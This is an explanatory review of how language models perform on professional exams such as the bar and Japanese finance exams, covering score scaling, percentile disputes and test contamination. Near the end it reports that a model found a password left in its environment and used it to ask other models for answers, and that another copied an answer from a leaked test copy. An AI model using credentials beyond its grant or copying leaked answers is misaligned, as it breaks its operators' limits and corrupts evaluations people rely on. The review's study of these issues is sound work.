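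An exam may be harder one year than the next, so examiners repeat some questions from earlier sittings. If this year's candidates do as well as last year's on the repeated questions but worse on the new ones, the new questions are harder, and fewer correct answers should be enough to show the same ability. The exam body then converts the number of correct answers to a *scaled score*, so that a given score represents the same ability every year. For the bar exam, Martínez had to use an unofficial conversion chart.

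Essays need another step, because graders may be stricter in one year than in another. Bar examiners adjust the essay scores so that they have the same average and spread as the multiple-choice scores:

scaled essay score = *M* + *S* × (*g* − *m*) ÷ *s*

Here *g* is the candidate's grade, *m* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of all candidates' essay grades, and *M* and *S* are the average and standard deviation of their multiple-choice scores. An essay score therefore depends on how well the other candidates wrote.

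Exams also differ in how they combine scores from their parts. On the Uniform Bar Exam, a strong result in one part can make up for a weak one in another. The South Korean engineering exam requires at least 40 points in each subject and 60 overall. GPT-4o's lowest subject score on that exam was 68, in materials and related laws.

CFA Institute does not publish the percentage that candidates need to pass. Patel and colleagues took their Level III pass mark, 63%, from the preparation website 300Hours, but other estimates put it at 65%. With direct answers, GPT-4o scored 63.6% on the multiple-choice questions and 62.8% on the written ones, an average of 63.2%, which passes at 63% but fails at 65%. The standard error of this average is roughly 3 points, so even an official pass mark would not have settled whether GPT-4o passes.

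### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known dispute over a model's exam score concerns GPT-4 and the Uniform Bar Exam, whose successor NCBE introduced in July 2026. The Uniform Bar Exam is scored out of 400 points, with 200 for the 200 multiple-choice questions, 120 for six essays and 80 for two performance tasks. The states that use it set pass marks between 260 and 273.

In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) took the multiple-choice questions from an official practice exam, and the essays and tasks from July 2022. They ran the multiple-choice questions three times for each combination of prompt and settings. GPT-4 averaged 75.7% on these questions, compared with 68% for human candidates, and they converted its average to 157 points.

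"GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" reports that GPT-4 was given the essays and performance tasks one sub-question at a time, because it then wrote more detailed answers. Human candidates get the whole question at once and have to divide their time. Two of its authors, a law professor and a practising lawyer, graded the answers together on the usual six-point scale. They had no official rubric and compared GPT-4's answers with good ones by real candidates. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both the essays and the tasks. Its best essay was on evidence (5.0) and its worst on civil procedure (3.5). It scored 297 points in total, with 157 for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the tasks. ChatGPT scored 213.

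GPT-4's points for the written part match a simple proportion. Its grade of 4.2 out of 6 is 70%, and 70% of the 120 and 80 points available is 84 and 56, for a total of 140 out of 200. Bar examiners would have scaled the grades against those of other candidates. Suppose the human candidates averaged 3.5 on the written part with a standard deviation of 0.7, and 140 on the multiple-choice part with a standard deviation of 16. GPT-4's 4.2 would then be worth 156 points. If the candidates had averaged 4.5 on the written part, it would be worth 133. We would need the candidates' grades to tell which figure is closer.

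GPT-4's pass is fairly safe. It scored 157 points on the multiple-choice part, so even in Arizona, which has the highest pass mark, it needed 116 of the 200 written points to pass. Scaled the same way, that is an average grade of about 3.5. Martínez agrees that the essay scores would have to be badly wrong to overturn the pass.

The claim that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of candidates is much weaker. NCBE does not publish percentiles for the exam. An early draft of the paper by Katz and colleagues, which Courthouse News hosts as *gpt 4 passes bar exam* (2024), puts GPT-4 near the 90th percentile in a footnote. The footnote cites "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration" but does not name the exam. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, gives the same percentile but no comparison group. According to Reuters' *Stellar or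 so-so?* (2023), the researchers used the February 2019 exam in Illinois for the comparison.

February candidates are a weak comparison group because most of them have failed the exam before. In Illinois, 426 of the 710 candidates in February 2021 were retaking the exam. In February 2023, 43% of the state's candidates passed, compared with 68% in July. Martínez therefore recalculated GPT-4's percentile against other groups, using OpenAI's reported score of 298.

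| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The figures for February and July come from Illinois percentile charts. Martínez had no such chart for first-time candidates, so he assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution. NCBE gives their average multiple-choice score as 143.8. The essay scores have the same average after scaling, so the average total is 287.6. He worked out the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate, and his results imply that it is about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is therefore about 0.3 standard deviations above the average, higher than the scores of about 62% of first-time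 candidates.

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez excluded everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. This removed 31% of first-time candidates and left 69%. Another 31% of first-time candidates passed but scored below GPT-4, so GPT-4 outscored 45% of those who passed (31 ÷ 69). In his abstract, Martínez reports the 48th percentile, which is the figure in his table for a score of 300.

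The 15th percentile for essays is the least certain of these estimates because it depends on the assumption that everyone who passed scored at least 135 on the written part. But a candidate who scores 150 on the multiple-choice questions and 125 on the essays also passes. Martínez concedes that the assumption is implausible but expects the errors for the two parts to cancel out. The true percentile for essays is probably somewhat higher.

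None of these percentiles accounts for chance. Under Martínez's conversions, a standard error of 3 percentage points on the multiple-choice part equals about 5 points on the exam's scale. Even if the essay score were exact, the 95% interval for GPT-4's total would run from about 288 to 308, or from about the 50th to the 72nd percentile of first-time candidates, still well short of the 90th.

Martínez also doubts the essay grades. Official graders have a detailed rubric for each question, while Katz and colleagues used sample answers from Maryland whose grades are unknown. Official graders also undergo training and first grade 30 practice essays without knowing who wrote them, so that they all apply the same standard. The two authors who graded GPT-4's essays did neither, and they knew that they were grading a model. Other lawyers whom they asked for a second opinion gave the same grades or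 higher ones. These lawyers received "blinded samples" according to the draft, but only "selected samples" according to the published version. Martínez notes that GPT-4 did much worse on other writing exams, such as the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, where OpenAI placed it between the 8th and the 22nd percentile. If its bar essays deserved nine points fewer, they would fall from the 48th to the 31st percentile of July candidates.

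Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared it with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have harmed law students' learning. Neither argument justifies using the February exam. They also promised to clear up misunderstandings in the final version of their paper. Its main text reports the total of 297 points but gives no percentile for it. Martínez has the better case on the choice of comparison group. A claim about "test takers" in general should at least use the July exam, and a claim about lawyers should use people who passed.

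Alexander (2024), in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, reports from a talk by Martínez that bar candidates gain nothing by scoring far above the pass mark, so many of them could do better than they do. Even against the best comparison group, a high percentile on the bar exam therefore means less than one on an exam that ranks its candidates, such as the Polish medical exam.

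### Later models on law exams

*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) covers four multiple-choice exams for law schools and judicial posts in India, and uses the best human candidate's score as its standard. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat that score on all four exams. On average over several years, it was 14.3 points ahead on the admission test for graduate law programmes and 25.3 points ahead on the exam for Delhi's higher judiciary. GPT-5 Chat also did much better than the top candidates on the graduate admission test, but only about matched them on the exam for Delhi's lower judiciary.

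Some earlier systems for Japan's bar exam split each multiple-choice question into separate statements and judged them one at a time, which makes it easier to score well. A model that judges 90% of statements correctly would get all five statements in a question right only 59% of the time, if its errors are independent. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) reports the first language model to pass with the original questions and the official scoring. Its developers trained it on questions in the exam's own format and had it check its answers. They have not yet tried it on the essays.

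By October 2026, Gemma 4 12B, a small general model with no special training in Japanese law, could pass the multiple-choice part when it had statutes to consult. Its score of 101 points comes from a single run. Another model failed with 92 points, so Gemma cleared the pass mark by at most eight.

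## How can exam questions be kept out of a model's training data?

Exam bodies set pass marks on the assumption that candidates have not seen the questions. They ensure this by keeping the questions secret until the exam starts. Researchers who test a language model have much less control, because they did not choose its training data and usually cannot inspect it. They can only pick questions that are unlikely to be in that data, or try to prevent memorized questions from helping the model.

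### How questions leak

Most leaks start when exam bodies put past papers online, often with answers. Preparation sites copy the papers and add explanations, and candidates discuss them on forums. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found more leaked answers for older sets of medical exam questions than for most newer ones, probably because the older sets have had more time to spread.

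Translated and reworded copies of test questions are harder to catch because developers mostly search their training data for identical text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-4, for example, looked for matching strings of 50 characters, and a Spanish translation of an English question contains almost none. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data, for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. In one set of programming problems, every problem had at least one such copy, and in another 76% did. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the copies. The figures for exam questions may be higher or lower.

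After the main training on web text, developers *fine-tune* a model by training it further on smaller, selected sets of examples. These sets can also contain test questions. One of Olmo 3's fine-tuning sets included, word for word, at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test made of logic puzzles, yet the developers reported the model's score on that test. Outsiders could find the mistake only because the data were public, and the developers have since corrected it.

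Testing a model can also leak the questions. A researcher who uses a model through an online service sends every question to the company that runs it, and if the company trains on what users send, the exam may end up in its next model's training data. Using an LLM judge through such a service sends the company the answer key as well. Sugiura and colleagues had models from OpenAI and Anthropic grade the written answers in JFinBench, so both companies received answer keys to a test that ranks their own models. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Search-Time Data Contamination* that published records of a test are also a risk, but they published their own complete logs so that others could check their results.

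### Restricting access

Questions from a paid practice pack can end up in a model's training data, though researchers sometimes argue that they cannot. A paywall stops the programs that collect web pages, but it does not stop a customer from posting the questions elsewhere. Candidates also post questions from exams that are meant to stay secret, and CyberCertBench consists of such questions.

Restricted datasets have leaked in the same way. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, two collections of expert-level academic questions, limit access to them on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. Han and colleagues found open copies that other users had uploaded there. Developers can also obtain paid material themselves. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that they may train on non-public databases, which a web search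 would not reveal. A paywall therefore makes leakage less likely but does not rule it out. A researcher who relies on one should at least search the web for a sample of the questions.

Holding out a set of questions, such as the unpublished half of FinExam-10K, keeps the researcher's own file off the web, but it doesn't help if the questions are public elsewhere. *Pass or Fail?* (Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis, 2026) presents two test sets built from Greek school and university entrance exams, and withholds 222 items from 2026 and 64 from 2019. The Greek government publishes those exam papers online, so a developer who collects Greek web pages may have the questions anyway. The four models ranked much the same on the withheld items as on the public ones, but this is weak evidence about leakage because both parts come from public papers. Still, the 2026 items can't have been in the training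 data of any model except Gemma 4, because the other three came out before 2026.

Withholding questions also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key. And the questions still go to every company whose model the researcher tests online. Researchers can ask for a data retention agreement, in which the company promises to delete the questions after answering them, or at least not to train on them. They have to trust the company to keep its promise, and the agreement must cover every company that handles the questions. For example, Sugiura and colleagues reached 11 of their 12 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to the companies running the models. Researchers can avoid sending questions to any company if they test *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, on local machines.

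Some makers of test sets add a *canary string*, a unique marker that lets developers find the file and leave it out of their training data. It works only if developers look for it and everyone who copies the file keeps it. Han and colleagues found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA with the marker removed. The marker helps even less with certification exam questions, because it does not appear in the exam body's own PDF or on the preparation sites that copied the PDF.

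### Rewriting the questions

If the questions are already public, researchers can change them so that memory no longer helps. The answer to the depreciation question in the first section is A, $8,000. If a researcher reorders the options, a model that has memorised the letter gets the question wrong, but one that has memorised "$8,000" still gets it right. If the researcher also raises the machine's price to $60,000, the memorised amount is wrong, and the model has to calculate. Many questions in law and medicine have no number to change, so researchers reword them instead.

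The best-known attempt concerns MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, including law and medicine, that developers long used to compare models. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MMLU-CF*, built a replacement meant to be free of contamination. They extracted 2.7 million questions from more than 3,000 websites, selected 20,000, published half and kept the other half closed. They then applied three rules:

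1. GPT-4o rephrases the question.
2. A program shuffles the options.
3. With a probability of 50%, the program replaces one option with "None of the other choices". If it replaces the correct option, the new text becomes the correct answer.

GPT-4o had scored 88.0% on MMLU and scored 73.4% on the new test, a drop of 14.6 points. All 50 models in the comparison scored lower, though the top five kept their order. Zhao and colleagues see the drops as evidence that contamination had inflated the old scores. They also applied the rules one at a time to both tests, which makes it possible to check this for GPT-4o:

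| Version of the questions | MMLU | MMLU-CF |
|---|---|---|
| Before rewriting | 88.0% | 79.8% |
| Rephrased | 86.1% | 78.6% |
| Rephrased and shuffled | 85.0% | 77.9% |
| All three rules | 79.8% | 73.4% |

More than half of the drop, 8.2 points, came before any rewriting. It may partly reflect leaked MMLU questions, but the new questions were also meant to be harder. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate difficulty from 0 to 9 and sampled around level 6, whereas nearly a third of MMLU's questions fall below level 4. Another 4.5 points come from the third rule, which they say makes the questions harder. Rephrasing and shuffling, which should not change the difficulty, account for only 1.9 points.

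Comparing the two columns gives a better estimate of the effect of leakage. Rephrasing and shuffling lowered GPT-4o's score by 3.0 points on MMLU and 1.9 on the new questions. If memory of the exact wording explains the difference, it added about one point to the MMLU score. The full set of rules lowered the scores by 8.2 and 6.4 points, which would mean that memory added about two. So most of the 14.6 points probably come from harder questions. In 2023, *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* similarly found that leakage made little difference to MMLU scores, although it found leaked questions in all six multiple-choice tests it examined, from 1% to 47% of the questions. The estimate of one to two points would be too low, however, if a model can still use what it remembers after a question has been reworded.

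That seems to happen often. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of changing questions, including synonyms, translation into Chinese or French, extra wrong options and new questions modelled on the old ones. They started from ten models that had passed three checks for contamination, then trained each one on the test questions. They judged each method by two measures:

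- *Fidelity* is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the change. A low value means that the changed questions test something else.
- *Resistance* is the share of changed questions on which the model gets the same result whether or not it has trained on the originals.

Suppose a clean model answers 60 of 100 changed questions correctly. After training on the original questions, it answers the same 60 correctly and 25 more. The result is the same on 75 questions (60 right and 15 wrong both times), so resistance is 75%. Unchanged questions have 100% fidelity by definition, but usually low resistance.

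Sun and colleagues compared 20 methods with leaving the questions unchanged, using five tests. No method had significantly higher resistance on all five, and none did well on both measures. Requiring an improvement on every test is a strict standard, since a method may help on only some of them. The models were also fairly small, with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Still, a researcher cannot assume that a reworded past exam paper is as good as a new one.

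### Exams newer than the model: JFinBench

Professional exams regularly provide questions newer than the model, because experts write a new edition at least once a year. *JFinBench* (November 2026), by Sugiura and colleagues, uses the 2026 editions of six Japanese exams, held between May and August. One covers accounting and auditing, one tax, one financial planning, and one bank counter services. The other two cover bookkeeping, and one of these is taken mainly by commercial high school students. Of the 321 items, 193 are multiple-choice and 128 need a written answer, from a single amount to an essay.

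A new edition is useful only if researchers can prepare it quickly. In JFinBench, a model transcribes each page of the exam PDF, and a program compares the result with the characters stored in the file to catch missing or invented text. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, then writes separate code for each exam that splits the transcript into items, attaches the options and answer key, and cuts out the figures. Finally, an author compares every item with the printed page and describes any mistakes in plain language, and Claude Code corrects them. In early versions, this check caught statements wrongly treated as answer options, page notes in the middle of questions, and missing figures. The check took about 12 hours for all six exams, or a little over two minutes per item.

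Each prompt gives the exam date and the date of the law that applies, 1 April 2026. Sugiura and colleagues ran every model three times, first without tools and then with a terminal and web access. The overall score gives each exam equal weight. The table shows seven of the 12 models.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Reported knowledge cutoff | Without tools | With tools and web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
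| Claude Fable 5 | June | January 2026 | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 30 April 2026 | 93.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | March 2026 | 88.8% | 94.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | None | 83.4% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | None | 73.1% | 91.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | April | None | 59.1% | 74.7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | August | None | 57.7% | 87.6% |

All six exams took place after every reported training cutoff, but only three of the 12 developers' entries include a cutoff. Seven of the models were released after the last exam, and five of those have no reported cutoff, so their developers could have trained them on the questions. Sugiura and colleagues also caution that developers define cutoffs differently and may fine-tune a model on data from after its stated cutoff.

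A release date is better evidence than a reported cutoff. Kimi K2.6 came out in April, before any of the exams. Claude Fable 5 came out in June, so it cannot have trained on the tax accountant exam of 4 to 6 August, and it still had the best score on it, 79.4%. That was its lowest score on any of the six exams, probably because the tax exam is harder and not because leaks helped it on the others. GPT-6 Astra also had its lowest score on the tax exam, 73.7%, even though it came out after that exam.

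New editions also test whether a model's answers reflect current law. One accounting question depends on rules that Japan amended in March 2026, two months after Claude Fable 5's reported cutoff. Without tools, the model failed to answer correctly in any of three runs, and it used the old rules in two of them. With web access, it looked up the current rules and answered correctly all three times.

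Web access helped the weaker models most. GLM 5.3 Flash gained 29.9 points, while Claude Fable 5 gained only 0.6. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed model shrank from 12.4 points to 4.4. The ranking changed little, although GPT-6 Astra overtook Claude Fable 5. The scores with tools are slightly inflated, because Sugiura and colleagues tried two or three programs for running each model and reported the best result.

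JFinBench's questions will not remain unseen by models for long. Sugiura and colleagues have put the accounting exam on Hugging Face with its answers, as its licence allows, and later models may train on it. For copyright reasons, they publish only instructions for rebuilding the two bookkeeping exams' items from the original PDFs, which also keeps one more copy off the web. The lasting remedy is to rebuild the benchmark from each new edition of the exams.

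### New questions of an old type

A new edition of an exam repeats the question types of earlier ones. For example, questions on Japan's accounting exam often list four statements, and the candidate must pick the two that are correct. A model trained on years of past papers has therefore trained on many similar questions, even though the new ones were not in its training data.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested how much such practice helps. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on half of the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, then tested it on both halves. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the half it had trained on and the half it had never seen. Training on reworded copies of the questions helped as much as training on exact copies. On ZebraLogic, training on half of the puzzles raised accuracy by 11.5 points on those puzzles and by 6.5 on the rest.

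In a more realistic experiment, only about 4 in 10,000 training examples were reworded test questions, the rate that Spiesberger and colleagues estimate for real training data. Accuracy on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on texts that resembled the test questions but did not pose the same problems made almost no difference.

The gains mostly did not carry over to related tests, so Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the test rather than become better at reasoning. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the gains. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective puzzles used as the comparison for MuSR, barely above the 24% expected from guessing, and a test that is too hard for a model may not show a modest improvement. The training examples also contained reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, which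 may explain part of the gains.

None of these tests is a professional exam, but the same effect probably helps models on new editions of old exams. Human candidates also practise on past papers, so this effect alone does not make it unfair to compare their scores with a model's. But although a high score on a new edition cannot come from remembering its questions, it does not show how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

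### Answers found on the web during the test

A model that can search the web may find the answer to a question it never saw in training. It may search for a few terms from the question, open a preparation site that has the same question, and copy the answer. Even a new exam is at risk once someone has published the answer key.

In 2025, Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested three search-based models from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam. The models retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face for about 3.4% of the questions. In one case, a model worked out its own answer, then found a different one in the copy and gave that instead. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 percentage points. This lowers the score on the whole test by only about half a point, because so few questions were affected. However, the researchers looked for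 copies only on Hugging Face, so the true effect may be larger.

Exam questions are more exposed when a model can search the web. Wang and colleagues tested Tongyi Deep Research, a model that searches the web in many steps, on six sets of medical questions. One set, MedMCQA, comes from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. The model opened a page that gave the answer for nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions. It scored 87.3% with web search and 72.5% without.

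Most of this gain seems to come from ordinary research rather than from finding leaked answers. By Wang and colleagues' counts, the model correctly answered about 95% of the questions with leaked answers and about 85% of the others, so leaving out the leaked questions would lower its score by only two or three points. However, the automatic check for leaks missed about one in six in a comparison with human labels on another test.

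A model may also find the answer online to a question it could have answered without searching. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can hardly have mattered. Anthropic tested the effect of leaks directly on BrowseComp, a test of web research. It found 11 answers that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached in unintended ways, then blocked the pages and reran the questions. The model still answered 8 of the 11 correctly. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 still answered 5 of 11 correctly. Counting how often a model sees an answer therefore overstates the effect on its score, and rerunning the affected questions with the pages blocked gives a better estimate.

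Researchers can block known sources in advance, but a list of banned sites is never complete. They can also limit the search to pages from before the exam, but search engines do this badly. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, asked models to forecast events that had already happened, using search results filtered to before a set date. Google's filter still let through a page that revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo's did so for 55%. One reason is that websites update old pages without changing the date.

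The most reliable solution is to limit models to a fixed collection of documents saved before the exam. For a law or tax exam, it could contain the statutes and official guidelines in force on the exam date. This would suit JFinBench well, since the models consulted the Japanese government's database of statutes more often than any other website. However, such a test no longer measures how well a model finds information on the open web.

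Sugiura and colleagues let the models search the open web but told them not to consult answer keys, and had another model review the record of every attempt. It found 8 attempts out of 11,556 in which an answer had appeared in a search result and the model's final answer matched it. These attempts scored zero, although the models had not searched for answer keys in any of them. The low number is encouraging, but the reviewing model was given only the first 1,500 and last 500 characters of each search result or web page, so it could have missed an answer in the middle of a long page.

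Models can also get help in ways that no list of websites covers. In early trials excluded from the results, Sugiura and colleagues accidentally left a password for OpenRouter in the models' working environment and left out the figures for a question on inheritance tax. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the password and used it to send 59 requests to other models, asking them to solve the problem and asking one of them which past or mock exam it came from. The instructions did not forbid this. Researchers who give a model web access should also remove any passwords it does not need and state whether it may ask other models for help.

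## How can one tell whether a model has already seen the questions?

Many exam papers were public long before anyone tested a model on them, so preventive measures come too late. Researchers can still look for signs that a model trained on the questions, though the signs they can check depend on their access to the model. A few developers, including those of Olmo 3, publish the training data. Others publish only the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which let a researcher run the model and read the probability it assigns to each *token* (a word or part of a word). Many commercial models return only text. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) covers more than 50 techniques for these levels of access. The table lists the main kinds.

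| Method | What the researcher needs | What can cause a false alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Training data | Quotations and stock phrases | Translated or reworded copies |
| Completing an item or a hidden option | Text replies | Gaps that a well-informed reader can fill | Items the model learned but cannot recite |
| Published against shuffled order | Token probabilities | Papers sorted by topic or difficulty | Items that leaked one at a time |
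| Probability of rare words | Token probabilities | Simple or familiar wording | Items the model saw only once or twice |
| Accuracy before and after the cutoff | Text replies and dates | A harder new exam, or new law | Leaks after the stated cutoff |
| Original against reworded items | Text replies | Rewording that makes an item harder | Memory that survives the rewording |

### Searching the training data

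According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI searched the model's training data for exam questions. It removed spaces and symbols from both the questions and the data, picked three random strings of 50 characters from each question, and flagged the question if any of them appeared in the data. It then scored each exam again without the flagged questions and reported the lower of the two results.

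The search flagged none of the bar exam questions but 39% of those on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Without the flagged questions, the text-only version of GPT-4 scored 167 on the LSAT instead of 161. Leakage could still have helped the model, because the flagged questions may have been harder than the rest.

Checking three short strings can also miss a partial copy. If a web page quotes half of a long question, all three strings will fall outside the quoted half about one time in eight. OpenAI checked only the questions, not the answers, and did not check the smaller datasets it used for later training.

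Such a search also misses reworded copies, which can help a model a great deal. *CoreEval* (2025) cites earlier research in which a model with only 13 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on some tests after training on paraphrased test questions. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe another gap, in which a question has never leaked but the training data contains the case report or court ruling it was based on. This matters less for licensing exams than for tests of reasoning about unfamiliar cases, because licensing exams test published knowledge and human candidates may read the same ruling.

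Researchers without the training data sometimes search the web instead. In the first of three experiments in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) took 513 questions from MMLU, nine from each of its 57 subjects, and entered the start of each question into a search engine. They flagged a question if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions overall and 44.4% in professional accounting, though the latter is only four of the nine questions.

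A question's presence on the web shows only that developers could have collected it. Reddy M and Karmakar also estimate that leakage added about 4 points to the models' accuracy. They calculated this figure, rather than measuring it, by multiplying the accuracy (74%) by the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4.

### Asking the model for the missing part

If a model has memorised a question, it may be able to recite it. *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* tested this on sets of medical questions by giving models the first half of each question and asking them to write the second. A program scored how similar each answer was to the original text, based on the number of characters that would have to change to make them match. OpenAI's models had median scores of only 20% to 25%, and several open-weight models scored higher.

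If a model is given the start of a long case description and its continuation closely matches the original, that is strong evidence of memorisation, because a description that opens with a patient's age, blood pressure and history could continue in many ways. A poor match is only weak evidence that the model has not seen the question. The model may know the answer without being able to recite the question, and developers may have trained it not to reproduce long passages from its training data.

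Multiple-choice questions allow a shorter test. The researcher shows the model the question, marks the correct answer, hides one of the wrong options (a distractor) and asks for its exact wording. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-4 recovered the hidden option exactly for 57% of MMLU questions. An exact match suggests that the model remembers the question but doesn't prove it, because a good distractor reflects a common mistake and a knowledgeable reader can sometimes work it out. In the depreciation question from the first section, for example, adding the resale price instead of subtracting it gives the missing "$12,000".

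Reddy M and Karmakar gave this test to six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B. They also blanked out one long word in each question and asked the models to fill it in. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option exactly in 14.2% of cases, reproduced at least half of its words in 45.8%, and guessed the missing word in 47.4%. Reddy M and Karmakar flagged a question if a model guessed the missing word or reproduced at least half of the option's words. On average, they flagged 72.5% of the questions. They conclude that the models had memorised most of the questions.

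This figure is almost certainly far too high, because Reddy M and Karmakar compare the models with a random choice from the whole vocabulary, which would find the missing word about once in 50,000 attempts. Language models are trained to predict words from their context. Most people could supply the missing word in "A doctor prescribes amoxicillin for a patient with a severe ____ to penicillin" without having seen the question. A fair baseline would come from new questions of the same kind, which the experiment did not include.

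The results for DeepSeek-R1 look like the result of a technical fault. It never reproduced a word or an option exactly, yet it recovered at least half of the option more often than any other model (76.6%). In another experiment, it answered only 29.2% of the questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Reddy M and Karmakar infer that it stored the ideas behind the questions but not their wording. A simpler explanation is that the scoring program read DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning instead of its final answer. That reasoning would contain many of an option's words but never match it exactly.

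Nananukul and Kejriwal showed twelve models only the four answer options from each of 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to write the missing question. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each result matched the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%, and the weakest model on 9.3%.

Few of these matches repeated the original wording closely. The reconstructions that the judge accepted contained on average 18.5% of the original's words, with rare words counting for more, compared with 10.9% for those it rejected. The models had to write a question that tests the same knowledge, which they can sometimes infer from four distinctive options. If the options are four drugs for gout, the question is probably about treating gout. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore treat reconstruction only as an indirect sign of memory. Models that answered more questions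 correctly could also reconstruct more of them (a correlation of 0.87), which could reflect either more memorisation or more medical knowledge.

### Comparing the published order with shuffled ones

A model that trained on a file of exam questions met them in the file's order. After reading question 12, it may find the opening of question 13 more likely than it otherwise would. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer that order, as long as the order is arbitrary. The test has three steps:

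1. Join the questions in their published order, without their numbers, and have the model compute the probability of each token given the text before it. Add up the logarithms of these probabilities.
2. Shuffle the questions at random 99 times and calculate the same total for each order.
3. Count how many shuffled orders score at least as high as the published one. If this number is *k*, then *p* = (*k* + 1) ÷ 100.

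If the published order scores higher than all 99 random orders, *k* is 0 and *p* is 0.01. For a model that has never seen the exam, each of the 100 orders is equally likely to score highest, so the published one would do so by chance one time in a hundred. If four random orders scored higher than the published one, *p* would be 0.05.

The test does not work with text replies alone. An exam of 100 questions with 60 tokens each has 6,000 tokens. Even if the model gave every token a probability of one half, the probability of the whole text would be about 1 in 10<sup>1806</sup>, which is too small to estimate by sampling texts from the model and counting how often the exam appears. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for a method that also works on closed models, and reconstruction needs only the model's text replies.

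The test assumes that the order of the questions is arbitrary, but many real exams go topic by topic or from easy to hard. Even a model that has never seen the exam may assign such an order a higher probability. To reduce this problem, the researcher can shuffle only within each topic and keep the items of a vignette together. The test also misses questions that leaked individually, for example on a forum or on a preparation site that shows them in random order. If it is run on 20 clean exams with a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A low *p* also does not show how many questions the model could answer from memory.

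### Looking at the least likely words

Another test uses the words that are hardest to predict. In the vignette about the retired teacher, most words are easy to predict from the ones before them, but "$600,000" and "20%" are not. A model that has memorised the text will give these a higher probability than one that has not seen it. The researcher takes the least likely tokens of each item, for example the lowest 5%, averages the logarithms of their probabilities, and compares this average with the one for similar text that the model cannot have seen.

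If a model predicts the text of a single question well, that is very weak evidence that it has seen the question, because some texts are easy to predict even when they are new. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detection in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* and tested three assumptions that detection methods commonly rely on. The tests for single items did little better than guessing on texts from the models' main training.

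*Dataset inference* pools these weak signals. It combines several probability scores for each item and checks whether, as a group, the suspect items look more familiar to the model than a comparison group. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested this method and two related ones:

- *Dataset inference* compares the suspect items with real ones that the model has never seen.
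- *Post-hoc dataset inference* is for researchers who have no such items. A second model writes the comparison texts.
- *CoDeC* shows the model another item from the same set before each item. A new example usually helps a model predict the next item, but it may not help one that already knows the set. If the example lowers the model's confidence on more than 80% of the items, the method reports contamination.

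Zarzecki and colleagues began with Pythia, a family of models whose training data are public, so they knew which texts the models had been trained on. Using 2,000 texts from each source, they ran 32 checks per method. Dataset inference was right in 28 and its post-hoc version in 12. CoDeC was right in 16, because it reported contamination every time, including for the half of the texts that were not in the training data. Across all their experiments, which covered 25 models and included medical question sets, the three methods were right in 201 of 335 checks, or 60%.

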